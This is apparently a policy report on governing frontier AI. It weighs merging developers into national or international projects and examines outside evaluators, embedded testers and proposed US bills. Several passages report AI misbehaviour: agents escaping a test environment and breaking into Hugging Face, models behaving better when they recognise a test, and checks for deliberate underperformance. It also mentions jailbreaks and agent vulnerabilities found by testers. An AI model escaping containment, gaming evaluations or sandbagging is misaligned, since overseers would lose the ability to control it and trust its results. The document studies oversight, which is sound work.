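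Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, are more optimistic about secrecy. They point out that the US military kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 to 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But while the public did not find out during the war, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed details of the bomb's design to Soviet agents, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. The project is therefore poor evidence that putting development behind a single security perimeter can keep it secret from a rival state.

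### Fewer developers, fewer gambles

Some supporters of a merger argue that every additional developer adds another chance of disaster, even if nobody is racing. If each of five projects has an independent 5 percent chance of building an AI that escapes control, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent. They conclude that the world should take this risk as few times as possible and use the first safe systems to make later ones safer.

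The opposing view is that one successful developer could rescue the others. Suppose each developer has a 40 percent chance of learning how to align its AI. A single project then succeeds 40 percent of the time. With five independent developers, at least one succeeds 92 percent of the time, which is much better than a single project if one success is enough to protect everybody. But all five succeed only 1 percent of the time, which is much worse if one failure is enough to destroy everybody.

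The disagreement is therefore about whether aligned AI could contain misaligned AI. Sceptics think attack is easier than defence. An AI might release an engineered virus or extort a few powerful people, while defenders would have to protect everyone all the time. Optimists reply that a developer with an aligned AI could share its method, or use the AI to show regulators that other systems were dangerous. They also think a misaligned AI would be less dangerous in a world with many capable aligned systems than in one where no other system could match it.

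Whether a single project is safer may change as AI improves. Today's misaligned models are unlikely to cause an irreversible disaster on their own, so the best developer's discoveries may matter more than the worst developer's failures. Once models can design weapons of mass destruction, a single failure may matter more. This would favour keeping several developers for now and reducing their number later, although a merger during a crisis could be badly planned.

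The independence assumed in both calculations is also doubtful, because frontier developers use similar methods and may share the same blind spots. In that case, having five developers instead of one only slightly raises both the danger and the chance of finding a solution.

### Power without an outside rival

Forethought's main objection to a merger is political. A single project would control far more chips, money and talent than any company does now. With no competitor, it would have little reason to sell its best models, so everybody else would have weaker AI. It would probably also be close to the government, because a president can supervise one project much more closely than five.

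Putting development in a single project would make it easier for a small group to seize power. The group could secretly train the project's AI to obey them above everyone else, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice. A permanent dictatorship would be a disaster on a similar scale to losing control of AI. So a single project could make an AI takeover less likely and still raise the total risk of catastrophe.

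Lawmakers could limit the project's power by making it share its models with many companies, restricting its political spending and requiring it to publish information about its capabilities and risks. Forethought doubted that these limits would last, because a company shares its models to survive against competitors, whereas the project would share them only as long as its leaders kept to the policy. Forethought had also seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring the rules.

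But power is already concentrated among a few company heads. Gibbons compares their decisions to release powerful models with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to authorise a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to launch a first strike. Putting AI companies under a president would not solve the problem Gibbons describes unless the law also required other people to approve important decisions.

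Keeping the companies separate also wouldn't necessarily stop one from dominating. If AI improved itself very quickly, the leading company might pull so far ahead that its competitors no longer mattered. Forethought thinks governments could prevent this with outside oversight and rules that make the leader share. For example, the leader might have to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. These rules would preserve competition but also spread dangerous capabilities more widely.

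### Who would run it well?

A single project may be run worse than the best of several companies. Suppose three companies would run risks of 5, 10 and 30 percent if they built AGI, and each is equally likely to do so first. The average risk is 15 percent, so a merger helps only if the combined project has a lower risk than that. It might bring the best people and practices together, or it might inherit the management of the most careless company. If it were run badly, researchers could not move to a better developer, and the public would have nothing to compare it with.

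Hausenloy and colleagues, who favour centralising, concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest that fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, could replace a single site. This would keep some benefits of variety but be harder to secure.

Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless government project could be worse for national security than leaving development to companies, but takes no position on whether to merge. She proposes ways to make a government project safer. Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve the training of new models. Either technical staff or leaders could order an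 emergency pause.

Hastings-Woodhouse's model for urgent warnings is CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A government can therefore pass on a warning quickly, but its leaders may not act on it when they fear losing a race. She also wants the project to be willing to give up its goal of building AGI quickly if it finds no safe way to do so. That may be her hardest recommendation to follow, because the project would probably be created to beat rivals.

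### What Forethought's verdict depends on

Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which it acknowledges is lower than many people's estimates. Someone with a much higher estimate may reach the opposite conclusion.

Suppose a merger cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but adds three percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship. Suppose also that both outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 10 percent, the merger removes two points, so the total risk rises by one point. If it starts at 50 percent, the merger removes ten points, so the total falls by seven. The two effects cancel at a starting risk of 15 percent.

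However, a high estimate of takeover risk supports a merger only if merging would reduce that risk. Forethought thinks it would not reduce it much, because regulation could limit racing at home without a merger, and China would race harder in response to one. If China's response added more risk than the merger removed at home, a higher starting risk would strengthen the case against merging. China's reaction and the quality of regulation without a merger therefore matter at least as much as the 10 percent figure. Forethought says it could be wrong on both, since China might lack the compute to speed up and good regulation of a new field is hard to write.

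Some people think the argument is pointless because development will end up in one project anyway. They expect training to become too expensive for more than one developer, the leader to pull away from the rest, or the government to take over for reasons of national security. Forethought agrees that if a merger were certain, it would be better to start designing a good one now, but doubts that it is. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, for example, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments can also work closely with several contractors, as they do in defence.

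### National, allied and worldwide projects

The objection about power is strongest when one government controls the project, so some proposals spread control across several countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) compares the main options, which differ roughly as follows:

| Version | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | Fewer members and less bureaucracy | One government could control AGI |
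| Allied democracies | Members can check each other and combine their resources | Slower decisions and more places to defend against theft |
| Whole world | Greater legitimacy and a better chance of including China | Hard to agree on, with more concessions to authoritarian states |

The case for sharing control becomes stronger if the first project to build AGI could end up governing the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how this might happen. If alignment works, the project's board decides whom or what the AGI obeys. If the AGI then improves itself fast enough, the board soon controls a superintelligence that no army can resist. The board may choose to give power back, but no one could force it to. A private company is less likely to reach this position than a state, because its government could take it over first.

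In this scenario, Forethought would prefer several democratic governments to control the project under a temporary arrangement. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that no government could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Forethought considers full global democracy less feasible and possibly less safe. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people considered rule by a strong leader or the military a good form of government, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project.

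The detailed proposal takes its structure from Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in the 1960s. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the project's work. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to pass most decisions. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision but would need at least five other founders to pass one.

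Votes would mean little if the American government could seize the project, so half of the data centres would be in other member countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for all the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, if engineers could make this work. These safeguards would give smaller members power, but they might let a frightened government shut the project down for bad reasons.

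The United States would have to give up some control in return for money, talent and a secure supply of chips. Its allies have some bargaining power because they make essential equipment for chip factories. Forethought admits that the threats these allies might have to make look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they think AGI is close.

The 2026 paper tentatively concludes that an international project is the best feasible option, whereas the 2024 paper leaned against putting Western development in one project. These conclusions are compatible if control by several governments would resolve much of the objection about power. But it would not resolve the objections about competence or provoking China. The 2026 proposal would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so AGI would arrive sooner, but there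 would be more freedom to slow down at the end.

MAGIC, the worldwide project that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, has the opposite priority. It would be the only project in the world legally allowed to train advanced AI, and its researchers would start by building models no more capable than existing ones but provably safe. They would move to stronger models only after succeeding. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Everyone else would have to stay below 10^24 operations per training run, the same limit Scher and colleagues later chose for their treaty. *Taking control* (2023) explains that a worldwide limit on compute would let MAGIC do its research without being drawn into a race.

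Most of this reduction in racing comes from the ban, which countries could also adopt without a joint project. MAGIC adds a legal way for development to continue and a share of the benefits for countries that would otherwise have none. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether the ban is politically feasible, and they acknowledge that letting every country take part could make the project less secure.

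People sometimes call this kind of plan a "CERN for AI", after the European laboratory that runs the world's largest particle accelerator. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as a case of countries pooling resources that none could easily match alone. But CERN publishes its results and cannot stop anyone from building another accelerator. An AI laboratory run the same way would give public researchers more compute without ending the race between companies, and could add a competitor to it.

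### Centralising only pre-training

Another way to limit the project's power is to give it only part of the work. It could have a monopoly on pre-training, the first and broadest stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. The project would train new models and test them for catastrophic risks. Several private companies would then adapt the models to particular uses and compete to sell them.

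A single project that built models but left companies to sell them would end the domestic race to build larger models while keeping some of the benefits of competition. The project could not charge customers monopoly prices or favour its own products, because it would not sell any. Customers unhappy with one company's version of a model could switch to another's.

The division would be hard to maintain. Much of the recent progress in reasoning has come from training done after pre-training, so companies could keep racing at that stage unless regulators limited it too. The project would also have the newest models first, including models that can do AI research, and its leaders could secretly use them for other purposes. A ban on selling products would therefore reduce the project's commercial power more reliably than its ability to support a coup.

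### Moves towards a national project in 2026

American politicians built closer ties with the AI companies in 2026, mostly through investment and coordination. In June, Trump said the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) also describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and says Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. By early July, Altman was reportedly suggesting that each leading company give the government a 5 percent stake (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). PYMNTS reported that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

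A 5 percent stake would not merge the companies or give the government control over their research. It could even make slowing down harder, because the government would lose money if a slowdown reduced the value of its shares.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, sounds more like a national project. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says it joins 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and national laboratories. Officials have compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But its purpose is to apply AI to science, and in July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials, according to Huxiu's *美国启动创世纪计划* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them and companies only 19.

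Two measures announced in the autumn also do less than their names suggest, and neither replaces competing developers with a single one. An executive order of September 29 made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America ahead. Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes it as a four-member team, led by Jay Clayton, that coordinates federal work on AI.

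Commentators have argued for and against going as far as nationalisation. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for it in October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that oligarchs should not control what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer opposed government control or ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that major new technologies, especially in communications, eventually bring calls for far-reaching political control.

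A president might be able to create a single project without nationalising anything. The Defense Production Act lets the government compel companies to accept contracts and control the distribution of resources needed for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that a government project could use these powers to claim so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. A literal reading of the law seems to allow this, but people disagree about whether a president could do it in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

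## Government safety bodies and outside evaluators

As long as private companies build frontier AI, somebody outside them has to find out how dangerous their models are and whether the companies keep their promises. Government safety bodies can do this. Nonprofits and private firms do some of the same work, usually on terms the developer has agreed to.

### Four ways to lower the risk

Outside bodies can test models, share information between companies and governments, block dangerous models, and confirm that developers have slowed down when they said they would. Each task needs different access and powers:

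| Task | What the body must see | What it must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Models during training and internal use, their written reasoning, and versions without safeguards | Choose its own tests and publish the results |
| Sharing information | Accidents and near misses at every company | Warn other companies and governments without revealing trade secrets |
| Blocking a model | Evidence of danger before anybody uses the model, including the developer's own staff | Order a stop and defend the order in court |
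| Verifying restraint | How the company uses its compute and its newest models | Report to rivals who have reason to believe it |

Outside testers have often received only a nearly finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such testing misses the harm a model can do while the company is still developing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. It also misses company procedures that affect the danger, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

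Testers need time and a good view of the model's reasoning. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and said that testing capabilities before release was not enough alone to manage the risk. It got further with GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident in its results, so the test depended partly on OpenAI's honesty.

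The power to block a model is much less useful if it applies only to public releases, because by the time a company asks to release a model, its staff may have been using it for months, including to build the next one. A company that slows down also needs its rivals to believe that it has. In his September essay, Amodei described outside evaluators with employee-like access as the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

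### The British and American institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Neither started with the legal power to demand a model or stop a release, so they tested what companies agreed to share.

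In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and private testers, and that outside assessors had received early versions and release candidates of o3. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work.

The institutes found faults in companies' products and safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had discovered two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take over the computer the agent was using, in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. The same month, Anthropic reported that government testers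 had found a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past its safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, and that it had restructured the safeguards as a result.

These tests changed products, but neither company described cancelling or postponing a release because of them. They are good evidence that government testers can find faults companies have missed, though they don't show that voluntary testing could stop a launch a company badly wanted.

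Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast that the institute had already strengthened the companies' safeguards by being an independent voice. Irving is not a neutral judge, but the companies' own accounts support him. He also said that when AISI presented its own research to foreign governments together with work by METR or Apollo, the governments listened more than they would have to the nonprofits alone.

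The American government has since become more forceful. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Without a statute, approval depends heavily on who is president, and companies have less protection against arbitrary decisions by officials.

### Evaluators inside the companies

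Embedded evaluators work inside a company, where they can watch a model develop and talk to the people building it. Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

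This was a clear improvement on the earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

OpenAI followed on November 16. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four partners: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access, but the terms are much narrower:

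| Evaluator and company | Size or length | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Employee-like | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and information from staff needs its formal confirmation or independent proof |
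| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models used only inside the company |

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

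Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access. But Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research has negotiated a similar right to explain its limits, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement.

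Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new AI safety programme fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme breaks Altman's pledge, but welcomes the choice of partners and points out that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

METR now has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could assure each company that the other was slowing down. But its work at OpenAI covers only how models behave and how well the company monitors them, not how fast OpenAI is advancing.

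### What METR found at Anthropic

METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR's investigation began before the October announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team spent eleven weeks at the company, from mid-August to late October, and did the work of roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team conducted about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

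Both figures are very uncertain. METR said that a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have been surprising. The main measurement, a combined score from many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

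In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement, though not false, understated the acceleration by omitting how close the estimate was to two.

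A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, and thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

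In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. METR's report may have hastened this, but Anthropic had already written in its original filing that it might meet the threshold imminently.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason if diffusion speeds up the race, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in protecting its trade secrets.

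A government body could read the full evidence without publishing it, and a legislature could demand it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He also points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not accelerated. The clearest evidence of acceleration came from unreleased models, the kind that Transluce may not write about at OpenAI.

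### Can METR hold Anthropic to account?

When Amodei first announced the plan, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR discloses, and METR shares a research centre with some of those people. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

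The November findings partly answer the objection about independence, because METR publicly criticised how Anthropic had described a sensitive number, but they don't answer the other two. The July tally of signatures on the employees' statement implies that Anthropic had roughly 5,500 staff, so the investigation had about one full-time evaluator for every 2,200 employees. METR also had no power to make Anthropic correct the report or change its plans.

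More money might help with staffing but could create other conflicts. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the companies it evaluates. Funding evaluations through a levy on all frontier developers, and having a public body choose the evaluator, would remove some of this pressure.

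### Three bills and what each could stop

Members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ considerably in how far that power would reach, as Hashim and colleagues explain:

| Bill | What the government could stop | Who would do the testing | Main gap |
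|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Dangerous models | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | The release of any advanced model without approval | Independent organisations | No direct limit on the pace of development |
| SAFE AI Act (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Models that are unacceptably dangerous, growth in capabilities above a set rate, and AI research without enough human oversight | Government evaluators inside the companies | Most measures would start only after 18 months |

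The MONITOR Act would require developers to get permission before releasing a model. If the regulator lacked the staff or evidence to decide, the model would stay unreleased, whereas under a law that only allows the government to block models, the developer could release it.

A licence for releases would not have prevented the OpenAI incident in July, because the agents escaped before any release. The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, since evaluators would test models before the company used them internally. Even that might have been too late, because the agents escaped from a test environment. Catching such an escape would probably require supervision of training and test environments.

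The SAFE AI Act would also give CAISI a new power to limit how fast companies increase capabilities or the inputs to frontier development. CAISI could enforce several of the pacing rules discussed earlier and, according to Hashim and colleagues, could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. But most of the other measures would have to wait 18 months, which is as long as the entire full-speed takeoff in Gan's main scenario. At the rate METR estimates for Anthropic, 18 months would produce roughly three years of progress at the old pace.

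### False assurance

A test can raise risk if people become less careful after a model passes it. Suppose one new model in ten would cause a disaster if its developer used it without special precautions, and that precautions prevent three quarters of these disasters. If the developer takes precautions with every model, the risk is 2.5 percent per model.

Suppose that an outside body tests every model and keeps 60 percent of the dangerous ones out of use. The dangerous models it misses make up 4 percent of all models. If the developer keeps taking precautions, the risk falls to 1 percent. If the developer drops them for every model that passes, the risk rises to 4 percent. The test would have to catch three quarters of dangerous models to match the precautions it replaced.

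Weak evidence can look stronger once an outsider has reviewed it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of automating research because it could not easily do the jobs of entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests.

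A supporter of outside review can answer that an outside evaluator, METR, drew attention to the problem. METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to revise the public report afterwards. Evaluators can limit false assurance by stating publicly what they could not examine, and a regulator can require precautions even for models that pass. Both are harder if the company invites evaluators mainly to reassure customers and politicians.

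### Rules written for the leaders

Safety rules can protect large companies from competition. A $20 million audit is a nuisance to a trillion-dollar company but could ruin a new one. The leading companies also have the lobbyists and technical staff to influence the rules.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October is a good example of the second problem. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. It looked to him as if Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

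In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups called for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). Lawmakers could exempt small developers by applying the rules only above a certain amount of training compute.

Entrenching a few leading companies would not necessarily make a catastrophe more likely, since several of the race models discussed earlier predict less corner-cutting with fewer competitors. The greater danger is that a regulator dependent on those companies for expertise would hesitate to stop them. *Policy on the AI Exponential* allows for either a government agency or several licensed private evaluators. Private evaluators might hire good staff faster, but if companies could choose among them, the most lenient would have an advantage.

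### Slow and political decisions

Congress moves much more slowly than AI development. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. An agency with existing legal powers can act faster than a legislature, but it can still be too slow to stop a dangerous model, or can delay a safe one that would have replaced something worse.

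Officials may also use safety powers to reward friends and punish critics. In June Amodei proposed letting the government block a model only for unacceptable risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. He also wanted protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These limits would help a court recognise an abuse, but they might also prevent a regulator from acting on an unforeseen danger.

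Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a government can push a developer towards fewer restrictions. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026, and Anthropic has since asked the full court to reconsider (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

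*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a similar designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. As of mid-November, the appeals ruling still stood.

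The government's position has some merit, because voters can remove a president and many people would rather have elected leaders than a company decide how the armed forces fight. But if a developer's influence over its model is a security risk, safeguards could count as one too, since developers use the same influence to make models refuse dangerous requests. Companies might also tell a safety body less if they feared that another part of the government would punish them for their policies.

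One remedy is to keep the safety body separate from the departments that buy and use AI. Another is to write some limits on military use into law, so that they do not depend on a contract. Amodei has proposed that fully autonomous weapons be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. He worries that a drone army could carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers would be more likely to refuse.

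### Safety as national security

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. When the Commerce Department renamed the American institute CAISI, it also assigned the centre to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation and secure American dominance of international AI standards.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek that September mixed such aims with useful testing. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. That result is valuable to anyone choosing a model. But Beijing is unlikely to trust a body with a duty to promote American dominance as a neutral inspector, and officials who hear mainly about foreign threats may be less willing to slow down at home.

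Irving sees closeness to the security services as a strength. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires knowledge that governments keep secret, and AISI could work with the people who had it. Governments could keep this advantage by leaving misuse testing with national institutes and having a separate body, run jointly by the parties, verify international agreements.

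### The first standard may last

The first body to publish a workable standard may set the rules for everybody, because companies build their procedures around it and other governments copy it to save time. Irving advises newer institutes to do some research of their own, but to pool their evidence rather than each try to evaluate nearly every risk the way AISI does. Pooling evidence would be efficient, but a mistake in one institute's methods could spread to all the others.

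In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York used the same threshold to define frontier models in laws they passed later that year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, far below the threshold.

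The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so they must sign contracts before anyone has agreed on what an auditor should see. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord. If the government accepts this, narrow access for embedded evaluators could become the norm, and other companies would have little reason to offer as much access as Anthropic does.

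Adopting early rules that are easy to tighten is better than waiting for a perfect standard, because waiting would leave companies to set their own. California's law requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws, so states could still improve on a weak national standard. Transluce plans to use a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum to describe its working conditions at OpenAI, which should make them easier to compare with conditions elsewhere.

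### Where safety researchers should work

All these bodies need people who understand frontier AI, and many of those people work for AI companies. Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining AISI, said in June that many company safety researchers should leave for governments or nonprofits.

His main argument is about diminishing returns. The companies already employ many safety researchers, so if one left, colleagues would take over much of the work. Suppose a team's usefulness rises with the square root of its size. One more researcher then adds four times as much to an outside team of 25 as to a company team of 400. Moving to the outside team would be worthwhile unless the company's better access made its team more than four times as productive as an outside team of the same size.

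If 100 people moved, the teams would have 300 and 125 members, and the advantage of moving would fall from a factor of 4 to about 1.5. Irving likewise says it would probably be bad if every safety researcher left the companies at once.

The main reason to stay at an AI company is that an employee can see unreleased models, change how the company trains them and object before a decision is final. Transluce's six weeks of access to a handful of models is a poor substitute. Someone also has to build the safeguards that outsiders test, and a company that lost its most cautious staff might become more reckless.

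Irving has a stake in the question because he co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that is recruiting alignment researchers. His argument is strongest for people whose work at a company others could easily take over, and for public bodies that have legal powers and real access to frontier models. A researcher who joined an agency without either might learn less about those models than before and have no more power to stop one.
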